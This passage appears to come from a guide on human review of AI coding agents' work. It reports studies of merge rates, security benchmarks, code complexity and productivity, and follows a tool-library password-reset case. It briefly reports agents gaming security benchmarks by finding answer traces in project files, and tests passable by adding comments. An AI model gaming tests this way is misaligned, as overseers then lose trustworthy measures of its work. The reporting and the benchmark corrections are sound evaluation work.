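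Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a lesson for engineers, describes how this approach shifts people's attention to whether the change carries out the plan and whether the team can accept the risk. Somebody still has to understand the system well enough to make those judgements, and other critics address this requirement.

InfoQ reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code. This was probably true of large programs long before agents, because each engineer knew some parts well and relied on colleagues for the rest. Woodruff worries about the parts that engineers knew well. The amount of code a firm can review is limited by how many people understand it, and people gain much of that understanding by reviewing. If models approve each other's work, approval times fall, just as they would if people had better tools for reading code. A manager who sees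 only the approval times can't tell whether anybody still understands the changes.

He expects managers to face strong pressure. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding has.

An agent can often explain a part of the code when somebody needs it, but that person has to be able to tell when the explanation is wrong, and the need usually comes up during an outage. The argument about proxies is a good one for finding faults, but proxies don't replace the understanding that people used to pick up from reading the code. The approach also depends heavily on the classifier, because if it labels a dangerous change as routine, no person gets a chance to disagree. That is a strong reason to keep a fixed list of files that always need human review, since the list doesn't depend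 on a model's judgement.

Other teams can now adopt a version of this process, and they may end up with less review than they think. When Anthropic launched Code Review, it wrote that approving a pull request is "still a human call". In November 2026 it released a beta of Claude Approvals, which lets Claude approve changes wherever a team's policy file allows it. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* lists ways in which a pull request can merge when nobody but its author has looked at it:

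- The team never made the approval check compulsory in GitHub, so it reports a result but blocks nothing.
- The policy asks for one person, and the author counts as that person. If it asks for none, a change written by a bot can merge without anyone having seen it.
- GitHub requires one approval, and Claude's counts.
- The policy lets Claude approve but doesn't require a review first. Claude can then approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

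In the last case the team has recorded an approval without a review, which is hard to call supervision. The Claude Code team, by contrast, requires reviews to pass before the merge. Anthropic has also made it harder for an agent to change the rules unnoticed. Its `/ship` command, which opens a pull request and works on the problems that come back, won't commit changes to CLAUDE.md or to the folders that hold Claude's and GitHub's settings, so a person has to commit them.

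### The copy in the volunteers' mailbox

The tool library has no classifier, but a person should review a change like a login feature. The volunteer asks the professional programmer who also helps with the site to read the diff.

He stops at the line that sends the password reset email. The agent has reused the function that sends reservation confirmations, which is normally good practice. But he wrote that function three years ago and remembers that it copies every message to the library's general address, so that someone can answer questions about bookings. Twelve volunteers read that mailbox, and any of them could open a member's reset link before the member does, choose a new password, and log in as that member.

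All the tests pass. The link expires after 30 minutes and works only once, and the page gives the same reply for every address. Nobody wrote a test for who else receives the email, because the volunteer didn't know about the copies when she approved the plan. She had also tried the feature herself, and the email arrived in her inbox.

An AI reviewer could have noticed the second address in the function, but it would have had more trouble recognizing it as a problem, because nothing in the code shows that twelve people read the mailbox.

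The volunteer asks for reset emails to go only to the member. The agent makes the change and adds a test to check that each email has exactly one recipient. The volunteer then adds a line about the copies to CLAUDE.md and merges the pull request.

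## What do studies report about errors, and about the checks meant to catch them?

The second volunteer's review kept a serious flaw in the reset link from reaching any member. To find out how common such flaws are, researchers have examined thousands of changes and hundreds of test tasks. Their results, which often appear together as "error rates", measure at least five different things.

| Measure | What it counts | An example from the tool library |
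|---|---|---|
| Rejected changes | Pull requests that somebody closes without merging | Another volunteer had already built a reset link |
| Changes needing revision | Pull requests that change between submission and merging | The agent removes the copies to the shared mailbox |
| Defects | Behaviour that is wrong | The link never arrives if the address contains a capital letter |
| Security flaws | Weaknesses that an attacker can use | Twelve volunteers can open a member's link |
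| Maintenance cost | Extra work for whoever changes the code later | The 30-minute limit appears in five files, and all five need editing |

Catching errors in review can increase the number of changes counted as needing revision. The reset link is one of those changes, but its revision removed a security flaw. If nobody had looked at the code, it would have been counted as fine as submitted.

### Merged, revised and rejected pull requests

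In an early study, Watanabe and colleagues searched GitHub for pull requests that carried a note added by Claude Code and were opened between the tool's release on 24 February 2025 and 30 April. They matched 567 of these with 567 human pull requests by the same developers in the same 157 projects, going back as far as April 2024 to find enough.

| | Claude Code | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 475 (83.8%) | 516 (91.0%) |
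| Merged without revision | 261 | 302 |
| Unrevised share of merged pull requests | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Unrevised share of all pull requests | 46% | 53% |

The 54.9% excludes rejected pull requests. Projects merged about 46% of all the agent's pull requests without changes (0.838 × 0.549), compared with 53% of people's by the same calculation.

Of the 214 agent pull requests that changed before merging, 102 received at least one bug fix, or about one in five of all merged agent pull requests. In one case the agent had treated failed file operations as warnings, and the revision made the program stop instead of continuing with data that might be corrupted. Revisions also updated documentation (29.0%), reorganised code (27.1%) or tidied its style (23.4%), and many did more than one of these. The researchers did not sort the revisions to human pull requests in this way, so we can't tell whether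 people's code needed fewer bug fixes. Claude co-authored revisions in 88 of the 214, so people did not necessarily make the corrections by hand.

Rejections were a poor guide to errors. Maintainers closed 59 of the 92 rejected pull requests without explanation and another 11 because somebody had solved the problem differently. Five existed just to trigger automatic checks, and only four had a stated technical fault, such as breaking the user interface.

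A merge is also weak evidence that the code was good. Half of the merged agent pull requests were merged within 1.23 hours. A pull request merged without revision may have satisfied a careful reviewer, or nobody may have read it.

Larger collections of pull requests from several agents have followed. In the collection that most later studies use, projects again accepted agents' changes less often than people's, according to Farrag's summary. The findings of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on why agents' changes are rejected. In one, researchers labelled rejected pull requests by hand and mostly found abandoned reviews, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. The other study mostly found code that did not work properly, but it covered only rejected pull requests with review comments, and most rejected pull requests have none. A third study found that bigger changes were less likely to be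 merged whichever agent wrote them.

Another study in the summary found that people intervened in a smaller share of pull requests from agents than from humans. The typical pull request in every group had no comments on specific lines of code, so a pull request in these projects did not guarantee a detailed written review.

These studies can't show whether newer models do better, because their data are much older than the current tools. *Not All Agents Are Equal*, a September 2026 comparison of five agents, covers pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. OpenAI's Codex wrote 58% of them, and Claude Code wrote only 459.

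CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, reported in December 2025 that in a sample of 470 pull requests, those written with AI had about 1.7 times as many issues as those written by humans. An "issue" in such a count can be anything from a crash to an unclear name. The company also benefits if readers conclude that AI-written code needs more review.

### Code that works and code that is also secure

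Security benchmarks are better for tracking progress, because researchers can give the same tasks to each new model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, introduced a benchmark called SusVibes, with 186 tasks from real open source Python projects. They made each task as follows:

1. Find a change in which a project fixed a known security flaw.
2. Go back to the version just before the fix and delete the flawed feature.
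3. Write a request for the feature that describes what it should do, without mentioning the flaw.
4. Have an agent build the feature in the project, which has 236,000 lines of code on average.
5. Run tests of whether the feature works, then tests of whether the old flaw has returned.

The agent never sees the security tests, so it is in much the same position as an agent given the volunteer's one-line request. Claude 4 Sonnet in a research tool called SWE-agent produced working code most often, for 57.0% of the tasks, but its code was also secure for only 11.8%. About four in five of its working solutions therefore had the flaw. Claude Code with the same model produced working code for 41.4% of the tasks and code that was also secure for 5.9%.

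In one task, the agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a web framework. If an account has no usable password, Django's secure version runs a dummy check so that the reply takes the usual time. The agent's version replied immediately, so an attacker could work out which usernames exist by timing the replies.

The tool library's reset page could have the same weakness. It gives the same reply for every address, as the plan requires, and a test confirms that. But if the app sends the email before it replies, the page will respond more slowly to members' addresses than to strangers', and the test would still pass because it compares only the wording of the replies.

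Zhao and colleagues had already included a general reminder about security in their instructions. To test whether asking for secure code would help, they tried two stronger versions of the reminder with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Instruction | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| First choose the likely weaknesses from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Avoid this particular weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

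Even when the researchers named the weakness, the share of secure code rose by only 3.3 percentage points. When agents chose weaknesses from the list themselves, they picked about seven per task and often missed the right one. More of the code also failed to work, perhaps because the agents concentrated on security and neglected other requirements.

### What newer models have changed

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, has extended SusVibes to 200 tasks and reruns it as new models come out. The first three rows below come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the other three come from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*.

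| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |

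By September 2026, working solutions from the best agents were about three times as likely to be secure as those from Claude Sonnet 4, but most were still insecure. Fable 5.1 produced working code for 156 tasks, and 67 of those solutions were secure.

The gap persists because ordinary tests check what a program should do for its users. In one task, the compiler for the programming language Vyper had updated an array's recorded length before copying in the data, which defeated a safety check. Fable 5.1 got the order right. Swapping two lines would bring the flaw back without failing any test of the compiler's normal behaviour.

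The scores depend on the coding tool as well as the model. In *Claude Fable 5, take two*, Compagna (2026) reported that Fable 5 produced secure, working code for 19.6% of the tasks in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor. Some scores were too high at first because of two kinds of cheating. The fixes are public, so a model may reproduce one from its training data, and some agents found traces of the answer in the project's files. Endor Labs found both kinds and corrected the results (Compagna, 2026).

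*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), an independent benchmark, reports similar results. It has 150 scenarios built from real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Each scenario has three tasks, in which agents must write missing functions, whole files, or a large part of the project, for a total of 450 tasks. The security tests attack the running program. Five security experts rewrote them because a solution could sometimes pass the original tests by adding the right comment to the code.

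Six leading agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the best result. Agents that took more steps did not write more secure code, so letting an agent run longer is not a substitute for checking its work. Agents almost never secured code when its safety depended on an unstated policy. The copies to the tool library's mailbox were a problem of this kind.

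*SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some agents write less secure code because they less often plan and test for security risks. On SusVibes tasks where both GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 35B, produced working code, Qwen's code was less often secure, and Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test for the relevant risk. The researchers then trained Qwen on secure code and on planning and testing for security. Its share of SusVibes tasks with secure, working code rose by 11.5 percentage points for types of weakness not included in that training.

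### How to read the benchmark scores

The benchmarks contain only features in which a security flaw is possible, which excludes changes such as a new button colour. Wu and colleagues also deliberately favoured difficult features. The results therefore don't show that more than half of all the working code agents write has a security flaw. A solution that passes the security tests can also have a flaw they don't cover.

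The SusVibes scores also don't show that agents are less careful than people, because every task began with a human programmer who wrote a working feature with a security flaw. Scored the same way, those programmers' first versions would get 100% for working code and 0% for secure code. A fair comparison would need other programmers to build the same features from the same requests.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. Veracode, another security vendor, tested more than 100 models on 80 tasks in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed Veracode's security checks 70% of the time, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *OpenAI AI models lead secure code generation as rivals stagnate* (2025). That is much higher than any score on SusVibes, but the results don't contradict each other because the two tests use different tasks and checks.

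The benchmarks show that whether code works is poor evidence of whether it is secure. A vibe coder who confirms that a feature works has tested its functionality, which agents are already good at, but not its security.

### Flaws that reached real users

Counting flaws in software in use is harder, because someone has to find each flaw and trace it to the change that introduced it. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology trace published vulnerabilities this way and look for signs that an AI tool helped write the code. They attributed 6 vulnerabilities published in January 2026 to AI-written code, 15 in February and 35 in March.

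The true numbers are probably higher, since some tools leave no trace in a project's history. The amount of AI-written code also grew, so the rise in these numbers doesn't show that such code was becoming less secure. To compare its security with that of human-written code, the researchers would need to know how much of each was in use.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had announced that AI wrote all of the code. Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's database.

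Moltbook's site included its database key in the code it sent to every visitor's browser. This is normal for the database service Moltbook used, provided the owner sets rules for which records each visitor may see, but Moltbook had no such rules. The database exposed about 35,000 email addresses, private messages between agents, and about 1.5 million access tokens, which would have let an attacker take over the agents' accounts. Moltbook's team fixed the flaw within hours of hearing from Wiz.

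Schlicht's announcement shows who wrote the code but not whether anyone read it. Someone who only used the site would have noticed nothing wrong, since posts appeared and messages arrived. A reviewer would have needed to notice that something was missing, which is harder than spotting a wrong line. For this kind of app, a useful check is to request another user's data without logging in and confirm that the database rejects the request.

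### The cost of changing the code later

Code can work, be secure and still be hard to change. Researchers usually estimate how hard it is to change with *static analysis*, in which a tool examines code without running it. Two common measures come from a tool called SonarQube. One is the number of warnings about possible reliability, security or maintenance problems. The other is *cognitive complexity*, a score for how hard the code is to follow, which rises when conditions and loops are nested inside one another. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of projects that adopted Cursor, treats the warnings as an estimate of how much there is to investigate, because some are false alarms.

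*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) is the source of a widely repeated finding that warnings rose by about 18% and cognitive complexity by about 39% after projects adopted coding agents. The study tracked public projects monthly and compared those that adopted agents with those that had not. It analysed two groups of adopters separately, and the 18% and 39% figures are about midway between the two groups' results.

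| Change after adopting an agent | Projects new to AI tools | Projects that already used AI in their code editors |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36.3% | +3.1% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +76.6% | −6.3% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +17.7% | +19.0% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +34.9% | +42.9% |

Complexity rose clearly in both groups, even in the one that was not producing noticeably more code. The analysis accounted for project size, so growth alone is unlikely to explain the increase. The result for warnings is firm only for projects new to AI tools.

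Teams choose when to adopt an agent, though, and may do so just before ambitious work that would have made the code more complex anyway. The study also doesn't separate teams that read their agents' code from teams that didn't, so the increases apply to agentic coding in general and can't be attributed to vibe coding specifically.

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) comes closer to comparing looser with more structured practice. It groups projects that adopted agents by how far they had developed their saved AI configuration, such as a CLAUDE.md file. Cognitive complexity rose by 52.7% and warnings by 24.1% in the least developed group, compared with 26.7% and 14.0% in projects with more structured configuration. The more structured projects did not write less code.

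The instructions may not have caused this large difference, because a team that writes careful instructions for its agents probably also reviews their work carefully. The result for warnings is weaker than the one for complexity, because warnings in the least structured projects already looked unusual before those projects adopted agents. Farrag also cites two studies that raise doubts about whether instruction files help. In one, the files hardly changed agents' success on benchmark tasks. In the other, adding a file raised the share of merged pull requests in some projects and lowered it in others.

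Even in the more structured projects, complexity rose by more than a quarter. Structure seems to have limited the cost without removing it.

### What a review of 266 sources found

*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest collection of evidence. It is a *multivocal* literature review, meaning that it covers practitioners' reports, blogs and preprints as well as peer-reviewed research. The team selected 266 publications from January 2022 to September 2026, 76 of them peer-reviewed.

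For each outcome, they recorded whether the more credible empirical sources reported an improvement, a worsening, a mixed result or no effect, and then labelled the strength of the evidence.

| Outcome | Better | Worse | Mixed | No effect | Evidence label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity, short term | 34 | 3 | 14 | 4 | Weak |
| Productivity, long term | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | Moderate |
| Quality, short term | 13 | 15 | 33 | 0 | Weak |
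| Quality, long term | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Moderate |
| Defects, short term | 2 | 15 | 9 | 0 | Weak |
| Defects, long term | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Weak |
| Maintainability, short term | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Weak |
| Maintainability, long term | 2 | 15 | 1 | 1 | Weak |
| Reproducibility, short term | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Moderate |

The review calls an outcome contested, and its evidence "Weak", if at least one credible source reports an improvement and another reports a worsening, however many there are on each side. The evidence on long-term maintainability is therefore "Weak", although fifteen sources reported that it got worse and only two that it got better. Long-term quality has only three results, but its evidence is "Moderate", because a few sources can get a higher rating than many if none of them disagree.

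Siddeeq and colleagues also tested a less strict rule, which counts an outcome as contested only if the minority makes up at least a fifth of the results. Under this rule, the evidence on short-term productivity, short-term defects and long-term maintainability becomes Moderate. For those three outcomes, the direction most sources report is more informative than the label. Short-term quality stays Weak under either rule, and its results are divided.

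Counting sources can't show how large an effect is, and it gives a small survey the same weight as a study of hundreds of projects. Recording the results also took judgement, and the two researchers agreed on the direction of a result only 61% of the time before they settled their differences.

The review is also limited as a source for comparing vibe coding with supervised work, because its basic definition of vibe coding doesn't include how closely people read the code. Much of the measured evidence also comes from tests of models and tools. Among the sources on outcomes, only 34 of the 87 that directly studied people vibe coding included measurements, compared with 50 of the 72 that did not. Many of the other 53 studies of people vibe coding relied on what people said about their own work.

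The evidence is weakest on how well developers understand the code they accept. In a review of 155 sources on how developers' work is changing, about a quarter of the sources describe *cognitive debt*, the understanding that people put off when they accept code they haven't worked through. The review could not establish how that debt develops over time.

### Which safeguards have people tested?

Siddeeq and colleagues also found 272 instances in which a source discussed a safeguard, such as testing or code review. In 149 of these the source only recommended the safeguard, and in 85 the source described using it. Only 38, from 32 sources, involved an evaluation.

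| Safeguard | Evaluations | Beneficial | Mixed | Failed or left the problem in place | No separate result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 15 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Validation pipelines | 22 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Sandboxing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A *validation pipeline* is a set of automatic checks, such as tests and security scanners. In one of the four pipelines that failed, a scanner missed a flaw. In another, the code passed its functional tests but still had security problems, as in SusVibes. In a third, AI-generated tests made the repairs worse.

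Human review helped in eight of the nine evaluations that reported a separate result for it, and the ninth result was mixed. Validation pipelines helped in seven of the 18 evaluations that reported a separate result for them. The table's figures of 53% for human review and 32% for validation pipelines are not success rates, because they also count evaluations that gave no separate result, including six of human review.

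Human review therefore has the better record, but nobody tested the two safeguards on the same code. "Beneficial" can mean a small improvement or a large one. Several of the good results came from evaluations of a whole tool, of which the safeguard was only one part. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a study in which careful review achieved nothing.

### Why few studies compare reviewed with unreviewed work

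Siddeeq and colleagues concluded that the evidence does not show whether supervised agent work or unreviewed code generation leads to better results. The obvious study would run the same tasks with and without human code review and compare the errors, but several things make it difficult.

Teams don't choose at random what to review. The tool library's volunteer asked for a review of the login feature, but wouldn't have asked for one of a new background colour. In a simple comparison with unreviewed changes, reviewed changes might have more bugs because they were riskier to begin with. Review also finds errors that may otherwise go unrecorded for years.

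Unreviewed work is also hard to find. Researchers study public pull requests because GitHub keeps them, but much vibe-coded software never has a pull request or a list of known bugs. Even when a pull request exists, the record may not show how closely anyone read it. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, review data covered between 5% and 51% of pull requests, depending on the group.

Benchmarks allow like-for-like comparisons, but they usually leave people out. Wu and colleagues switched off the features that let an agent ask a person for help, so their results describe what an unreviewed agent produces. The results include no matching figure for the same code after review.

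Among the pull-request studies, Watanabe and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of review, because they compare submitted code with what was merged. In 102 of the 475 merged pull requests, the merged version included bug fixes that the submitted version lacked. But the submitters may have found some of those bugs without a reviewer's help, and nobody knows how many bugs remained. The falling share of reverts at Anthropic doesn't isolate the effect of review either.

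Researchers could now run a much better test of how well engineers catch flaws, because security benchmarks have hidden tests that identify the insecure solutions. Of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions, 67 passed the hidden security tests and 89 failed. Haynes estimates that having engineers review all 156 would cost about $7,800, assuming half an hour per solution at $100 an hour, compared with $672 for the computing that produced them. But no engineers were asked to do the review, so we don't know how many of the 89 flawed solutions they would have caught.

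An experiment could give those solutions to engineers who don't know which are which, and to an AI reviewer. The share of the 89 that each reviewer stopped would be its catch rate, and the share of the 67 that it wrongly rejected would be its false alarm rate. Anthropic used a similar method when it planted dangerous commands in permission prompts.

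## Which work and which people suit each practice?

Nobody has yet compared agents' work on the same tasks with and without human review, so anyone choosing between the two practices has to judge how much harm a fault would do and who would be harmed.

### Where vibe coding makes sense

A volunteer at a tool library needs labels for its 400 tools. She has Claude Code build a page that turns the library's spreadsheet into printable sheets, and she never opens the code. She asks for bigger shelf numbers when they come out too small, and she can see if the last label runs off the paper. The worst likely outcome is a wasted sheet of labels, which she could reprint in less time than it would take to read the code.

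Fowler recommends vibe coding for disposable software used only by its author or by a close group who understand and accept the risks. He points out that forgetting about the code limits the method but also accounts for much of its usefulness, because someone who never looks at code doesn't need to know how to program.

People also often vibe-code software that otherwise wouldn't exist. The professional programmer who helps the library has a few hours a month and would never have spent them on labels.

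Prototypes also suit vibe coding, in their case because the code only has to last long enough to answer a question. If the volunteers wonder whether members would prefer a calendar to a list of free dates, they can build a rough calendar in an afternoon, try it with invented bookings and delete it. Experienced developers agree about this more than about most things. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, all 12 respondents who mentioned prototypes or small projects considered them suitable for agents, and one wrote that a prototype of about 2,000 lines "can even be vibe coded efficiently".

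The volunteer has good reason to skip the code, but not to use bypass mode on a computer that holds the member records.

### What moves a project out of that class

According to Osmani, how much review a change needs depends on what happens when it breaks, how long the code will be used, and how many people have to understand it. A solo developer with no users can rely heavily on tests and has no team that needs to understand the code. Breakage can cause several kinds of harm, which are easier to recognise separately.

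| Feature | Why it matters | How the label page could acquire it |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's data | People who never accepted the risk now bear it | It prints the borrower's name and phone number |
| Money | A fault can charge people wrongly before anyone notices | It works out late fees |
| Long life | Somebody will have to change code that nobody has read | The library still depends on it in three years |
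| Several maintainers | One person's memory of the prompts is no longer enough | Two more volunteers start adding to it |
| Actions that can't be undone | Noticing the fault afterwards doesn't repair it | It emails every member whose tool is overdue |

Vibe coding seems a poor fit for code that must last, even if agents will maintain it. Fowler warns that it can quickly produce a lot of badly structured code, which is hard even for a model to change. Models may eventually cope with such code, but so far good structure seems to make their work easier too.

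A project usually acquires these features one at a time. The volunteer could request each addition to the label page in a single sentence, and the page would look much the same after it started printing phone numbers. Karpathy's MenuGen began as a personal project but no longer belonged to this class by the time it took payments. A sensible time to reconsider is therefore when somebody asks for a new feature. The volunteer could then have the programmer read the existing code, or treat it as a prototype and use what she has learned to build a supervised version.

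### Which tasks developers gave to agents

Huang and colleagues asked their 99 survey respondents about their most recent task with an agent, and about the tasks they preferred to do with and without one. They then grouped the answers by task and counted how many people considered each task suitable or unsuitable for an agent.

| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
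| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Writing documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Debugging in general | 12 | 8 |
| High-level planning, such as system design | 13 | 23 |
| Producing code that needs no changes or checking | 5 | 23 |
| Working with existing or legacy code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic or specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
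| Security-critical code | 2 | 5 |
| Replacing human decisions | 0 | 12 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks | 0 | 8 |

These counts include only people who happened to mention a task. Eight people ruled out high-stakes work, and the other 91 did not raise it. The respondents were also describing the agents of August to October 2025, and models have improved a lot since. The Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI systems can complete real freelance projects, gives a rough idea of the change. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Much of the index is design, video and audio work, so it can't show how much agents have improved at programming specifically.

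The row for complex tasks is probably the most outdated. Most of the 2025 respondents who mentioned such tasks would have advised against giving an agent anything like the translation of Bun, which Sumner merged the following May. The row for code that needs no changes is probably less outdated. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

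Better models affect the last two rows less, because those objections don't depend only on how often the agent is right. One respondent reviewed everything himself because he was responsible for whatever he delivered. Better models can meet part of the need for specialist knowledge, because they can learn tax rules but not local facts that nobody has written down.

### Who gets good results from Claude Code?

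The largest study of the people who use these tools is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic used models to infer everything from the session transcripts, without interviewing or testing anyone, and compared some of the results with automatic records, such as whether a session had changed any code.

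To estimate expertise, Claude rated each user from novice to expert on a five-point scale, using three signals:

- how precisely the user gave directions
- what the user asked Claude to verify
- whether the user mostly corrected Claude, or Claude mostly corrected the user.

The expertise rating applies to the task, not the person. A senior engineer asking their first question about Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she specifies exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong.

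Another classifier listed the important decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Users rated as experts got about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output from each prompt, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices.

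Anthropic measured success in two main ways. A session was a *judged success* if a model reading the whole transcript concluded that the user had achieved their goal. A *verified success* also needed at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit, or the user saying the result was right.

Novice sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. On the loosest measure, 77% of novice sessions and 91–92% of the others were at least partly successful. When sessions ran into trouble, such as errors or repeated failed attempts, novices abandoned 19% of them without having written any code, while everyone else abandoned 5–7%. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separated users in software occupations from the rest, so differences in the tasks people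 chose are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers slightly outperformed it. Anthropic concludes that knowing the subject of the work matters more than knowing how to code.

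### What a successful session leaves out

The ratings of expertise and success overlap. Asking Claude to verify something can raise a user's expertise rating, and verified success requires evidence such as passing tests. A user who types "write tests for this and run them" may therefore raise both scores. A session that goes badly may also make its user look less expert, because Claude has more to correct. Some of the gap between 15% and 28–33% could come from this overlap, and comparing similar tasks wouldn't remove it.

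The novices' verified success rate of 15% counts only sessions with hard evidence of success, so the other 85% may include successes too, such as when a novice got a working page and closed the window without comment. Anthropic suggests that managers' high scores may also reflect how people end their sessions, since managers may be more likely to say when they have what they asked for.

The gap between occupations may also be small because of who chooses to use Claude Code. A lawyer who opens it is probably more comfortable with technology than most lawyers, so the 29% may not apply to colleagues who have never tried it.

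More importantly, Anthropic couldn't see what happened after a session ended, including whether anyone used the code. The tool library's first reset link would have counted as a verified success because its tests passed, despite the copies in the shared mailbox. In the security benchmarks, too, most working solutions were insecure.

The study is good evidence that people who know their subject are better at getting what they ask for, but little evidence that they can supervise an agent's work. The first finding is encouraging for a volunteer who knows exactly what a tool label should look like. She also knew who read the shared mailbox, but only someone who knew the code could have told her that the reset email went there. Of Huang and colleagues' participants, 11 of the 13 observed and 65 of the 99 surveyed considered their existing expertise critical to using agents well. For many, that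 expertise included the ability to read and debug code.

### What supervision costs in time

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has run the best-known trials of whether AI saves programmers time. In the first, 16 experienced open source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects between February and June 2025. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers didn't notice the slowdown and overestimated how much AI had helped by an average of 40 percentage points.

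The 19% slowdown that people still quote was measured with tools from before most developers used agents. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI seemed to save time in this trial, but the 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data) included no effect.

| Evidence from METR | What it compares | Result |
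|---|---|---|
| Trial, early 2025 | The same developers with and without AI | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
| Trial, late 2025, original developers | With and without AI | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| Trial, late 2025, new developers | With and without AI | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| Survey, February–April 2026 | Workers' own estimates | 3 times as fast; 1.4 to 2 times the value |
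| Pilot, November 2026 | People using Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 | Same result in 4.4 hours instead of 8 |

METR thinks its late-2025 results probably underestimate how much AI speeds up developers. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. The trial therefore missed much of the work that AI helps with most. In an outside analysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated that AI sped up work by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially.

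The survey probably errs in the other direction, by overstating the gains. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, half of whom regularly used Claude Code, how much AI had changed their work. The median estimates were a threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in value, depending on the question. The increase in value is smaller because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. METR's staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

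METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the most recent study, has no group without AI. It measures how much a newer model helped people speed up one program. The task is narrow, but the comparison is carefully controlled. Overall, the evidence suggests that AI now saves experienced developers time, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

None of these results shows how much time supervision takes. METR compared work with and without AI, or work with two different models, but didn't compare reviewed agent work with unreviewed agent work. Reading the code takes time up front, and whether it saves more time later depends on faults that these trials didn't track.

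Anthropic has reported 25% more pull requests among people who use auto mode. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show how much approving each action by hand slows people down. People with a lot of routine work, or who were already opening more pull requests, have more reason to turn on auto mode. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more finished work, as Chen and Stratton found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026).

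A team can still make a rough estimate for a single change. Haynes estimates that a review costs $50, so it pays for itself if it has more than a 1 in 20 chance of preventing $1,000 of damage. A review of the label page can't pay for itself, because the page can't do $50 of damage. A single account stolen through the reset link could cost the library more than the review.

### Can people who delegate go on supervising?

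The second volunteer noticed the problem with the reset email because he remembered writing the function, which he would not have if an agent had written it.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured this effect in an experiment with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java by hand and another with an AI chat, and only read the description of a third piece. The researchers then planted faults in all three and asked participants to find them. They did not say in advance that the study was about understanding, because participants might then have studied the code more closely than usual.

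| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
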